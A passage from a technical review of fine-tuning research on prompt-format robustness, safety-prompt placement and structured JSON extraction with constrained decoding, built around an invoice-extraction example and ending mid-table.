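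During training, the model also answered trivia questions, each preceded by one worked example. After 300 steps, 90% of its answers to these questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it gave one of those two answers to more than 99% of requests to translate English into German. The fine-tuned model also answered "True" when asked to summarise an article about a Formula 1 race.

Wang and colleagues found that the model learned the format before the task. They shuffled the labels, which kept the format but removed any link between question and answer, and compared the gradients from the real and shuffled data. (A gradient shows how to change each weight to lower the loss fastest.) At the start of training, the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. After 400 steps, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2.

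Their remedy, ProMoT, gives the format somewhere else to go:

1. They freeze the model and train only a *soft prompt*, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input. Because training picks up the format first, most of it should end up in these vectors, which have too little capacity to learn the whole task.
2. They freeze the soft prompt, leave it attached, and train the model itself. The loss now gives the model little reason to learn the format again.

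When using the model, the developer attaches the soft prompt for tasks with the training format and removes it for everything else. ProMoT reached 92.8% on the trained task, compared with 92.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the trivia questions was 17.6% both before training and after ProMoT, but 0.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. The quality score for translation into German still fell from 4.0 to 2.0 with ProMoT, but ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to zero.

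The order of the two stages is essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, trivia accuracy was 0.8%. Accuracy was also almost zero when they fine-tuned with a worked example in ordinary language instead of a soft prompt.

ProMoT has an important limitation for strict compliance because the developer selects the format by attaching or removing the soft prompt. The training contains no examples in which a written instruction changes the format, so the model doesn't practice following such instructions.

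### Instructions that never change

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested that skill more directly. They fine-tuned models to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right, but the test prompts gave them other names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Success under the new instructions typically rose briefly during training, then fell to almost zero. Lin and colleagues also counted *valid* answers, which used the move names given in the prompt, whether or not the move was good. Validity started high and fell rapidly during training, so SFT had damaged an instruction-following ability the models already had.

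They then kept the new instructions in the prompt but scored the answers by the old names. Success returned to roughly its level on the training version. The models were still choosing good moves but answering "up" where the new instructions required "1".

To fix this, Lin and colleagues drew four random words for each training example and stated in the prompt which word meant which move, so a model could no longer predict the answer without reading the instruction. Models then did much better on move names they hadn't seen and still did well on the original version. The same approach worked in an arithmetic card game, where the value of the jack, queen and king varied.

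Rewording the rule would not have the same effect, because a model trained on a hundred paraphrases of "the moves are up, down, left and right" could still answer "up" without using any of them.

### Many wordings of one task

Rewording prompts also addresses the problem that users phrase requests differently from those in the training data. *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two prompts that differ by one word produce accuracies of 86.3% and 66.9% on the same dataset.

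For prompt-agnostic fine-tuning (PAFT), Wei and colleagues had ten language models write prompts for each task, then set aside 400 for training and 50 for testing. During training, PAFT picks a prompt at random, uses it for a few steps and then picks another, while the data and the desired answers stay the same.

The comparison used Llama 3 8B and five sets of reasoning and reading questions, with fine-tuning on a single prompt as the baseline. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy over the 50 unseen prompts, averaged over the five sets.

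| Training | Average accuracy | Spread across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 8.4 points |
| One prompt written by a person | 81.9% | 4.8 points |
| One prompt chosen by a search method | 83.3% | 3.6 points |
| PAFT, new prompt every four steps | 87.5% | 1.3 points |

About ten good training prompts usually produced most of the gain. But the unseen prompts came from the same ten models as the training prompts, so they may have been easier than the prompts real users write.

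The table also shows that fine-tuning on one prompt roughly halved the spread. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) focuses on this effect. Choi fine-tuned Qwen3 models to label passages "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" to a search query, using a single instruction in each training run, and then tested them with paraphrases. At 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, fine-tuning reduced the standard deviation of ranking quality across paraphrases by 54% to 71%. The 8-billion-parameter model was much steadier before fine-tuning, which made no clear difference to it overall. However, its sensitivity did depend on which instruction it was trained with.

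On a second dataset of product searches, fine-tuning seemed to make the 8-billion-parameter model more sensitive to wording when the model wrote out its label, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels. Over 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels, so invalid labels explain little of this difference. A developer who measures the effect of templates should score answers the way the application will read them.

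### New wordings on new tasks

PAFT and Choi test models on the task they were trained for. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, use a harder test, with new tasks as well as new wordings. They trained models on 48 datasets for tasks such as question answering, summarisation and topic classification, then tested them on 11 datasets for other kinds of task, such as working out what a pronoun refers to.

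People wrote several templates for each dataset. In one test example, the view of a cinema screen is blocked, and the model must choose whether the cause is whispering neighbours or a tall person in front. One template asks for the most plausible cause, while another turns the question into a sentence to complete.

Sadrieh and Štefánik compared four ways of arranging templates in training batches:

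- *Single* uses one template per dataset, as in ordinary SFT.
- *All shuffled* mixes all templates and examples at random.
- *One at a time* uses a single template in each batch and changes it between batches, much like PAFT.
- *All in one batch* puts every version of an example into the same batch.

They also tested two methods that add a term to the loss. PPCL penalises differences between the model's output probabilities for different wordings of the same example. CoIN makes the model's internal representations more similar for different wordings of the same example and less similar for different examples.

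The experiments used four models with no earlier instruction tuning. The two small models received full fine-tuning, and the two with 8 billion parameters used LoRA. The score is Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the sequence of words in an answer matches the reference answer. The table shows the score with each test dataset's worst template, averaged over datasets.

| Training method | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
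|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.308 | 0.210 | 0.416 | 0.519 |
| All shuffled | 0.406 | 0.310 | 0.485 | 0.458 |
| One at a time | 0.449 | 0.363 | 0.462 | 0.493 |
| All in one batch | 0.452 | 0.379 | 0.467 | 0.464 |
| PPCL | 0.368 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.392 | 0.302 | 0.480 | 0.530 |

Training on several templates helped the small models a great deal. With the templates used one at a time, the worst-template score rose by 0.141 for Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.153 for Llama3.2-1B. Training on more templates also means more training steps, so Sadrieh and Štefánik ran the single-template method for five passes over the data as a control, which produced at most a third of the gain.

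Llama3.1-8B was the exception. It already had the highest worst-template score after single-template training, and every other method except CoIN lowered that score, in some cases by a statistically significant amount. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that the strong starting point left little room for improvement, and note that the model made most of its progress in the first 1,000 steps.

No method came close to removing the effect of wording. Averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst templates ranged from 40% of the average score when all templates were in one batch to 57% with single-template training.

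### Why the added objectives gained so little

PPCL and CoIN rarely beat the best simple arrangement of templates. CoIN had the highest average score on Qwen3-8B, but its gain over the all-shuffled arrangement was small for a more complicated method (0.673 against 0.668).

Both methods had their intended effect, but mostly in the wrong place. CoIN separated examples strongly at the last token of the answer, where its extra loss applies. It lost most of this advantage at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to begin its answer.

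PPCL made the Llama models' output probabilities more similar across prompt wordings on the training tasks. But on new tasks, Llama3.2-1B's probabilities differed more between wordings after PPCL than after single-template training. The model had learned to treat particular wordings alike, and this didn't carry over to other wordings.

### Conflicting gradients

Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute the differences between batching methods to conflicts between gradients. They calculated a separate gradient for the same examples under each template. For 57% of the trainable weights in Llama3.2-1B and 64% in Llama3.1-8B, the gradients from at least two templates pointed in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size. The conflicts were strongest in the earliest layers, which depend most on the exact wording. Training on one template at a time keeps the conflicting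 gradients out of the same update.

These percentages make the conflict look worse than it is. If five templates had unrelated gradients, at least two would disagree on about 94% of the weights by chance. The actual gradients agreed fairly well, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.54. Determining how much of the conflict comes from wording would also require the same measurement for different examples in one template.

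The scores also don't fit this explanation well. The all-in-one-batch method should suffer most from the conflicts, yet it had the highest worst-template scores on both small models. But with the best templates, it scored lower than the one-at-a-time method.

The ranking of the methods isn't settled either. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, which used much the same models and data, Sadrieh (2026) found that the "all shuffled" method gave the best accuracy on three of the four models. A developer can reasonably start with this method, because random shuffling needs no special software.

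### The best wording depends on the example

Average accuracy over a dataset can hide how often a prompt's wording changes the answer. Suppose that with template A, a model gives the right answer for one invoice and the wrong answer for another, and with template B it does the reverse. Both templates score 50%, but switching between them changes whether the model is right about each invoice.

Sadrieh measures this with the fraction

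$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between the best and worst template averages}}{\text{average gap between best and worst template within one example}} .$$

It is 0 if the same templates are best and worst for every example, and 1 in the case of the two invoices. The average across models and test datasets was 0.54, so comparing template averages would miss more than half of the variation. Picking the best template for a dataset therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved.

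The thesis also proposes a training method, Prompt-TIES, to reduce this variation. It calculates one gradient per template and combines them in three steps:

1. It sets the smallest 20% of each gradient's values to zero.
2. For each weight, it adds up the remaining values and takes the sign of the total.
3. It averages only the values that have this sign.

A variant, Prompt-DARE, removes values at random in the first step and scales up the rest. On the two small models, both methods roughly halved the variation in score within an example. They also gave the best accuracy on Qwen3-0.6B but reduced accuracy on Llama3.2-1B. The advantage disappeared on the 8-billion-parameter models, possibly because LoRA's added matrices don't suit a merge that treats each weight separately.

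Less variation doesn't always mean more correct answers. Sadrieh examined the six test questions on which an ordinary model's answers varied most. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer for every wording on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

### A deliberate mismatch that preserved refusals

Lyu and colleagues found one exception to the usual advice to keep the prompt template the same in training and use. Developers often put a *safety prompt*, a fixed instruction to be helpful but avoid harm, before the user's message. The study found that it was better to leave this prompt out of fine-tuning and add it only when the model is used.

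To test this, Lyu and colleagues gave their mathematics models 400 direct requests for harmful help. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the answers rated 5. The table shows the results for Llama 2-Chat.

| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt at use | Problems solved | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Yes | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| No | No | 33.4% | 11.0% |
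| Yes | Yes | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| No | Yes | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Fine-tuning with the safety prompt made the model less safe than using no safety prompt at all. Fine-tuning without the prompt and adding it back when the model was used kept harmful answers near 1%, but lowered its mathematics score by 3.5 points. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same change reduced harmful answers from 27.0% to 4.5% and lowered the score by less than one point.

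Lyu and colleagues do not establish the mechanism, but the Sokoban results suggest one possibility. In the mathematics data, a direct answer always follows the safety prompt, so the model may learn to treat the prompt as text that does not call for refusal. Leaving the prompt out of training better preserves its earlier effect.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety test results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. The main contrast for Llama 2-Chat, 18.1% against 1.1%, is probably too large for such variation to explain. Lyu and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, and the standard deviations were 2.5 and 0.1 points.

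The method relies on an ability the model had before fine-tuning. A developer could try it with a format instruction that the model already obeys reliably. It can't help with an instruction that fine-tuning is supposed to teach, because the model has no earlier behaviour to preserve.

### What rewording can and cannot fix

For the invoice program, these results suggest that the chat template should never vary and that ten or so phrasings of the request may be enough. Rewording can make a model less dependent on a particular phrase, but it can't substitute for examples in which the rules change, such as those with a different key order or missing-value marker. Rewording may also address the smaller part of the problem, since changed wording reduced compliance less than the other changes did in the tests with cousin prompts.

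Most of these experiments score short answers, such as a label or a chosen option, so how much varied templates improve strict compliance is still largely unmeasured. Rouge-L, the main score in the 2026 comparison, would even give substantial credit to answers that break constraints. Scored against the exact invoice answer with the usual balance of precision and recall, the answer with reordered keys gets 0.70, the one wrapped in a sentence gets 0.74, and the one with the invented date, the most dangerous of the three, gets 0.82.

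The validity count in the Sokoban experiment comes closest to a test of strict compliance, but it covers only one rule in a puzzle. A fuller test would be to fine-tune the same model separately on three versions of a dataset: one with a single template, one with ten wordings, and one with ten wordings and changing rules. Counting strictly compliant answers on unseen wordings and rules would show what each kind of variety contributes.

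## Can fine-tuning make extraction and structured output exact?

Fine-tuning can teach even a small model to return the requested structure on most attempts, but some answers still break the schema. *Constrained decoding*, which blocks every token that would break a grammar or schema, can prevent most of these remaining errors. Neither method ensures that the extracted values are correct, so a developer should measure structure and values separately.

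### Four levels of success

Suppose the invoice program sends the model this schema along with the text of the Harbour Print invoice:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "supplier": {"type": "string"},
    "due_date": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "total": {"type": "number"}
  }
}
```

An answer can then succeed at four levels. Each answer in the table fails at the level it is listed with, but passes all the levels above it.

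| Level | Requirement | Answer that fails at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Parseable output | A JSON parser can read the text | `{"supplier": "Harbour Print Ltd", "due_date": null, "total": 186.00,}` |
| Schema-valid output | Types and nesting match the schema | `{"supplier": "Harbour Print Ltd", "due_date": null, "total": "186.00 euros"}` |
| Right fields | Every requested key is there, and no others | `{"supplier": "Harbour Print Ltd", "total": 186.00, "currency": "EUR"}` |
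| Right values | Every value agrees with the invoice | `{"supplier": "Harbour Print Ltd", "due_date": "2026-04-30", "total": 186.00}` |

The first answer fails because of the comma before the closing brace. The third lacks one key and adds another, yet a schema validator accepts it, because JSON Schema by default treats listed keys as optional and allows unlisted ones. Even an empty object, `{}`, is valid. Adding two lines to the schema, `"required"` with the three key names and `"additionalProperties": false`, would make the validator reject both the third answer and the empty object. Lists still need a separate check, because an answer that includes only two of an invoice's three line items can satisfy even a strict schema.

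### What a training example must settle

Each training answer has to be right at all four levels.

To make output parseable, the developer can write every training answer with the same JSON library. The training software must not cut off long answers, because a truncated example doesn't show the model how to close a long record. To make output match a schema, the developer puts the schema in the prompt and runs a validator on the answer. If the model will be used with new schemas, the training set needs many different schemas.

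To teach a model to return the right fields, every training answer should include all the requested keys, mark missing values the same way, and add nothing else. Answers from different sources can easily use different markers. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of model answers to the same web-page extraction requests. The original answers marked a missing value with the text "NA", while the newer ones used null or an empty value. Training on both sets without specifying the marker in the prompt would teach the model to switch between them.

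To get the values right, the examples need a rule about how closely a value must follow the source. Brach and colleagues had annotators correct a set of answers by hand. The annotators copied values from the page, replaced paraphrases with the original wording, and used null for anything the page didn't support. They could not use outside knowledge. Under these rules, "Harbour Print Limited" would be wrong, because the invoice has "Ltd".

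Copying word for word also makes the output easier to check, because code can search the invoice for each text value. The invented due date would fail this check because it isn't in the invoice. If the training examples convert dates to a standard format, the code has to convert the invoice's dates before comparing them.

Some extracted values can be judged correct only after someone has decided which field they belong in and how to format them. Zinnen, Mund and colleagues (2026), in *Lot Machine Multimodal Lot Extraction from Auction Catalogs*, extracted records from German auction catalogues of the early twentieth century. In the entry for a "Barockstuhl", a baroque chair, the word "Barock" could belong to the date, the title or the description. One model also frequently added "cm" to heights and widths that the reference answers gave as bare numbers. Training examples can teach a model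 these conventions only if they apply them consistently.

Fine-tuning makes models much better at copying passages. In *PVminerLLM*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to label statements in messages between patients and clinicians and to copy the passage that supports each label. They scored the copying by F1, which combines the share of copied passages that are correct with the share of correct passages that the model finds. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, F1 was 21.2% with a detailed prompt, 54.1% with two worked examples in the prompt, and 84.8% after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model with 70 billion parameters did only slightly better, at 87.0%.

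These figures don't measure exact copying. The scoring accepts a passage if the words it shares with the reference make up at least 60% of the words that appear in either one. A model that copies only three words of a five-word passage gets full credit.

### Small models that return the schema

*VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,777 one-page US government forms. The forms have 1,771 different schemas, so a model can't do well by learning one layout. The median form has 11 fields.

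To know the right answers without reading every form, Barzelay and colleagues started from empty forms:

1. They filled each box with a unique placeholder, such as "TXT_001".
2. A 24-billion-parameter model read the form and proposed a schema. The placeholder that it assigned to each field showed which box the field came from.
3. They replaced the placeholders with realistic names, addresses and other values.

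The values are therefore certain, but the model could have linked a box to the wrong field name. After automatic and human checks, Barzelay and colleagues estimate that about 98.5% of the reference fields are correct.

The prompt asked for valid JSON only, with null for missing fields, and explicitly told the models to return values and not the schema. Several models with fewer than 4 billion parameters returned the schema anyway, a failure that Barzelay and colleagues call *schema echo*. It takes two forms, which would look like this for the invoice:

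- Qwen3-VL 2B mostly extracted the right values but wrapped them in parts of the schema: `{"type": "object", "properties": {"supplier": "Harbour Print Ltd", …}}`.
- InternVL3.5 1B mostly copied the definitions and extracted nothing: `{"supplier": {"type": "string"}, …}`.

A validator would reject the second answer because the supplier must be text. It would accept the first under the loose invoice schema, which requires no keys and allows unlisted ones. A developer who relied on that validator would miss the problem.

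When reading the forms as images, Qwen3-VL 2B got 34.2% of fields right overall but 91.5% in documents where it avoided the echo. The keyword `$defs`, which lets a schema define a structure once and refer to it elsewhere, triggered the echo. In the affected models, 2% to 3% of outputs were non-compliant when the schema was flat, compared with 68% to 69% when it used `$defs`.

Barzelay and colleagues then wrote the definitions directly into the places that referred to them. On the forms with `$defs`, Qwen3-VL 2B's accuracy rose from 27.4% to 91.8%, and InternVL3.5 1B's from 22.3% to 73.9%. This change needs no training, so it is worth trying first. Pydantic, a widely used Python library, produces schemas with `$defs` by default.

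Fine-tuning also removed the failure. NuExtract 2.0 2B, a version of Qwen2-VL 2B fine-tuned for extraction, showed no schema echo and got 90.8% of fields right, compared with 9.7% for the original model. The share of documents with every field correct rose from 4.3% to 52.7%. Barzelay and colleagues conclude that a small model can learn to comply with a schema.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from training, because the prompt changed too. NuExtract received the task in its own published format, while the original model received the standard prompt with the schema. The format alone can matter: h2oVL, another small model family, received a template with empty values instead of a schema and never echoed it. But the original model got only 16.4% of fields right even on flat forms, where the other affected models rarely echoed the schema, so avoiding `$defs` would probably not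 have fixed its low accuracy. Running the original model with NuExtract's prompt format would separate the effect of training from that of the prompt.

The h2oVL models instead left many fields empty, though they produced the right structure. The version with 800 million parameters left 52% of fields empty and was 2.1 times as accurate on the first quarter of a form's fields as on the last quarter. Its answers could pass the first three levels while containing hardly any data.

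### From correct fields to correct documents

An accounting program needs every field in a record to be right, and a model can score high on single fields while still producing many faulty records. The table compares single-field accuracy with whole-record accuracy for four of the models in VAREX. The last column shows what the compounding formula predicts for a form with 11 fields if errors are independent.

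| Model | Fields correct | Documents fully correct | Predicted for 11 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 82.8% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 96.6% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 64.3% | 55.6% |
| NuExtract 2.0 2B | 90.8% | 52.7% | 34.6% |

The best model got 2% of fields wrong, yet about one document in six contained at least one error. The weaker models did better than the prediction, mainly because their errors were concentrated in certain documents. Variation in document length also helped, since short forms are easier to complete without a mistake.

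Faults in the reference answers make the best model, Gemini, look worse than it is. Barzelay and colleagues examined a sample of its errors and traced some of them, equal to 0.5% to 0.7% of all fields, to the benchmark. So about a quarter to a third of Gemini's apparent errors may not be errors.

### Fine-tuning on real extraction requests

Brach and colleagues give a fuller before-and-after comparison. Their requests, schemas and web pages came from people using ScrapeGraphAI, an open-source tool for extracting data from websites. GPT-5-nano, the teacher model, wrote a new answer to each request, and a filter discarded any answer that didn't match its schema. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on about 25,000 of these examples, computing the loss only on the answers.

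The test used 2,714 further examples, with greedy decoding and no constrained decoding. The table includes a larger model without this training. The value score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the values match the teacher's, with partial credit for similar text.

| Measure | Original 1.7B | Fine-tuned 1.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 95.4% | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| Matches the schema | 79.5% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
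| Missing keys per answer | 1.90 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Extra keys per answer | 2.64 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Value score | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed the share of answers that could be parsed, but it cut the share that parsed and then violated the schema from 15.9% to 3.9%. More than half of the remaining schema failures were therefore answers that could not be parsed. Extra keys became rarer than in the larger model's answers, and the values improved but remained weak.

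The data was split randomly into training and test sets, so many test examples shared a page, or a schema and response, with a training example. Brach and colleagues later found only 527 test examples without such overlap. On a sample of 100 of these, the fine-tuned model's output matched the schema 90% of the time, with a 95% interval of 84% to 95%. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain the model's high compliance rate.

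#### The teacher's values

Three of the researchers also checked the teacher, GPT-5-nano, on the same 100 examples by comparing every value in its answers with the web page. All 100 answers had passed the schema filter, but 77 needed at least one edit. The researchers changed 272 of 858 values (31.7%), added 23 and removed 44.

A filter that tests only the schema can therefore let through training answers with perfect structure but poor values. This is consistent with the uneven result of the fine-tuning but may not fully explain it. The larger Qwen model, which never trained on these answers, had a similarly low value score, and the score is unreliable for short strings such as names and prices.

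Brach and colleagues also ran two commercial models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using their built-in structured output modes. On the whole test set, GPT-5.6 matched the schema in 98.8% of answers and Claude in 98.3%, compared with 91.9% for the fine-tuned model in the same run. The gap was wider for the 72 schemas with at least 200 keys, where the rates were 90.3% for GPT-5.6, 93.1% for Claude and 72.2% for the fine-tuned model.

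Better structure again did not make the values accurate. Against the hand-corrected answers, GPT-5.6 had a value score of 0.60, Claude 0.50 and the fine-tuned model 0.45. The teacher scored 0.64, but the comparison favours it because the annotators started from its drafts. These scores are not percentages of correct values.

ScrapeGraphAI, which makes the tool, funded the study. Three of the four authors are co-founders or employees of the company, and some own shares in it. They have an interest in showing that the company's data are useful for training, though the human check counts against those data.

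#### One fixed format

A model that needs only one format has an easier task. In *ProfVLM*, Bianchi, Staiano and Liotta (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to judge people's skill from videos of activities such as cooking or basketball. Every training answer consisted of a skill-level label and a comment. The prompt didn't mention this format, and the model didn't follow it before training. After one pass over the data, the label was correctly formatted in every answer, and by the end of training both parts were.

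The model had learned a habit here, since it had no instruction to follow and only one format to produce. Bianchi and colleagues still suggest constrained decoding for uses that need a strict guarantee.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding leaves the model's weights alone and changes how the software picks each token:

1. Before the model writes anything, the software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that define which texts are valid.
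2. At each step, the model gives every token a probability, as usual.
3. The software works out which tokens could continue the text towards a valid result and sets the probability of all others to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.
5. It updates its position in the grammar and repeats the process. It allows the model to end the answer only when the object is complete.

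If $V$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, the new probability is

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in V} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \in V, \qquad p'_i = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

In the earlier invoice example, the opening brace had a probability of 0.8 and "Here" had 0.2. The grammar rules out "Here", so the brace gets a probability of 1. The model starts with the brace on every run, whatever the temperature or prompt wording.

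After the key `"due_date":`, the grammar allows only null or an opening quotation mark, so the model can't output a bare number or another brace. It can still invent a date.

A badly designed schema can force the model to invent a value. Suppose an invoice has no due date, and the model gives null a probability of 0.97, but the schema accepts only text for that field. The software blocks null, so the model has to choose among tokens that together had a probability of 0.03. It will probably write a date that isn't in the invoice. The schema therefore needs to allow a marker for a missing value, such as null, in every field that a document might lack.

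OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives early figures for training with and without constrained decoding. A version of GPT-4o trained to understand complicated schemas matched them in 93% of cases on OpenAI's benchmark, and in 100% when constrained decoding was added. An older GPT-4 model scored below 40%. The models are long out of date, but the comparison shows that training can bring a large improvement and still leave one answer in fourteen unusable.

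The guarantee covers the first two levels, and the third as far as the schema lists required keys and forbids others, but the values can still be wrong. According to OpenAI, the guarantee holds only if the model does not refuse the request, the answer finishes before the token limit, and the schema uses only supported features.

### When structured-output modes lower validity

The condition about supported features matters a great deal. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on extracting data from 35 PDF documents, including credit agreements, research papers and company filings. The five schemas had between 12 and 369 keys. The models returned valid output in 107 of 210 attempts (51%) when the schema was in the prompt, but in only 77 (37%) with the providers' structured-output modes, which use constrained decoding.

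All three providers rejected the résumé schema in structured-output mode, so valid results for résumés fell from 26 to zero. This accounts for most of the overall drop of 30 valid results. The 369-key schema for company filings, which takes about 24,400 tokens to answer completely, never produced valid output in either mode.

Brach and colleagues found the same kind of rejection with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its structured-output mode rejected 4.5% of requests with the simplest schemas and 91% with the most complex, excluding requests that failed because of a rate limit. Usually the schema was too large or used features that the service didn't support. When the service accepted a schema, 99.9% of the answers complied with it.

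The effect on values in *ExtractBench* was mixed. GPT-5's share of correct fields in credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping to the grammar may compete with the model's attention to the document. That mechanism is doubtful because the software that blocks tokens runs outside the model. The sample is also small. The drop amounts to 22 fields, and a single invalid answer would lose all 13 fields in a document.

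On research papers, the structured mode raised the share of fields correct from 0% to 32.3% for GPT-5 and from 6.2% to 51.0% for GPT-5.2. Over all documents, however, GPT-5 got 123 fields right without the structured mode and 124 with it.

### Valid structure with wrong values

Constrained decoding can also turn an obvious failure into a hidden one. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, tested how well 22 models turned 995 emails, such as requests for sick leave, into JSON. The table gives totals for three set-ups. A mistake is a wrong value or an extra key, and one answer can contain several.

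| Set-up | Perfect answers | Mistakes | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and example in the prompt | 7,791 | 14,171 | 1,597 |
| Schema enforced, but not in the prompt | 6,129 | 28,903 | 135 |
| Both | 7,646 | 20,652 | 18 |

Enforcing the schema nearly eliminated unusable answers, but the number of perfect answers fell slightly. Some increase in mistakes was inevitable, because an answer that doesn't parse has no values to count. That can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-R1 14B had almost no unusable answers to begin with and its perfect answers still fell from 433 to 364. The table also shows that the schema should stay in the prompt even when the software enforces it.

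The effect of constrained decoding on accuracy depends heavily on the model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* separates the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it. Across three models, the effect of asking ranged from a 5.7-point gain in accuracy to a 3.4-point loss. Enforcing a JSON grammar then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The range is even wider in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), where constrained decoding raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but cut the first-attempt accuracy of the much larger Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%.

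The formula for the blocked tokens suggests a reason. The constraint changes almost nothing if the allowed tokens already have 99% of the probability, but if they have 2%, it forces the model to start with output it was unlikely to produce, and every later token builds on that start. Measuring how much probability the software removes at each step would test this explanation, and would also help developers detect when a model and a schema don't suit each other.

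*The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that a small model often needs to write down intermediate steps, such as partial sums, to work out an answer, and that a rigid schema leaves no place for them. The model can then produce output that fits the schema but contains a wrong answer.

The remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) tested this on a word puzzle with six Qwen models. After the same reasoning, constraining the final JSON raised average accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points over leaving it unconstrained. For five of the six models, the gain was smaller than the reported spread in the results, so the safest conclusion is that the constraint did no harm. OpenAI similarly recommends putting a reasoning field before the answer field in the schema.

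### A simpler schema, a better result

The results on auction catalogues are more favourable to constrained decoding. Zinnen and colleagues applied a single flat schema with 13 text fields, such as creator, title and dimensions, to 152 catalogue pages containing 1,378 lots. They scored each record from 0 to 1 by how closely its keys and values resembled the reference.

| Model | Schema in the prompt | Constrained decoding |
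|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The constraint helped two models slightly and hurt one slightly. It mattered far more for models with compressed weights that ran on a local computer, which never produced valid JSON without it.

The constrained runs left the schema out of the prompt. This hurt results in tests by Tenckhoff and colleagues, so Zinnen and colleagues might have seen larger gains if they had included it. One person annotated all the records, and the score covers only lots whose number the model read correctly, so a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 isn't a good reason to choose one method over another.

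This result is compatible with *ExtractBench*. Providers have little reason to reject a flat schema with 13 text fields, while most of the losses in *ExtractBench* came from a schema that no provider accepted.

### Choosing a method

The two methods solve different problems, so the choice depends on where the answers fail.

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| The service accepts the schema, but answers sometimes don't parse or match it | Constrained decoding, with the schema also in the prompt |
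| Answers match the schema, but nulls, copied names or number formats are wrong | Fine-tuning on answers with checked values |
| A small model has to handle many schemas | Both |
| The service rejects the schema | A simpler schema or several smaller ones; otherwise fine-tuning, a validator and retries |
| The answer requires calculation or comparison | Free reasoning first, then a constrained answer |

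Constrained decoding is the natural place to start for the invoice program because the schema is small and the method needs no training data. It also keeps the structure valid every time, as long as the answer finishes. Fine-tuning becomes worthwhile if the model keeps inventing due dates or rewriting suppliers' names, because a grammar can't express a rule that depends on what the invoice contains. Reinforcement learning can also reward correct JSON, which a later section covers.

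When a developer combines fine-tuning with a grammar that constrains the output, the training answers should have exactly the form that the grammar allows. If the examples put the total first but the grammar requires the supplier first, training makes a token more probable and the software then blocks it. A constraint is most likely to do harm in this situation.

Testing the fine-tuned model with the constraint switched off also helps. If compliance without it is 70%, the software is often forcing the model away from the answer it would otherwise give, and the values are worth checking more closely. If compliance is 99%, the constraint rarely intervenes and mostly protects against the last few failures.

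Splitting a large schema reduces the risk of rejection and the length of each answer. A developer could split a company filing with 369 fields into one request for each part of the accounts, but would have to check that values such as dates and currencies agree between the parts. Ferguson and colleagues propose research on this approach but didn't test it.

Extracted values need to be checked whichever decoding method is used. For fields copied word for word, the program can search the source text and send any invoice with an unmatched value to a clerk. This catches a due date that the model invented, but not a real date that it took from the wrong line. For example, the Harbour Print invoice carries the date 31 March 2026, which would pass the search even if the model wrongly returned it as the due date. Measuring how often this happens requires comparing the model's output with answers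 that a person has checked.

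## Can fine-tuning teach a model to keep a required order?

An answer can contain every correct value and still fail because the values are in the wrong order. Fine-tuning helps models complete all the steps of a multi-step request. It probably also helps them arrange items as instructed, but few experiments have measured order separately from other constraints.

### Three demands on order

A prompt can make order matter in three ways, and each needs its own test.

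| Demand | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
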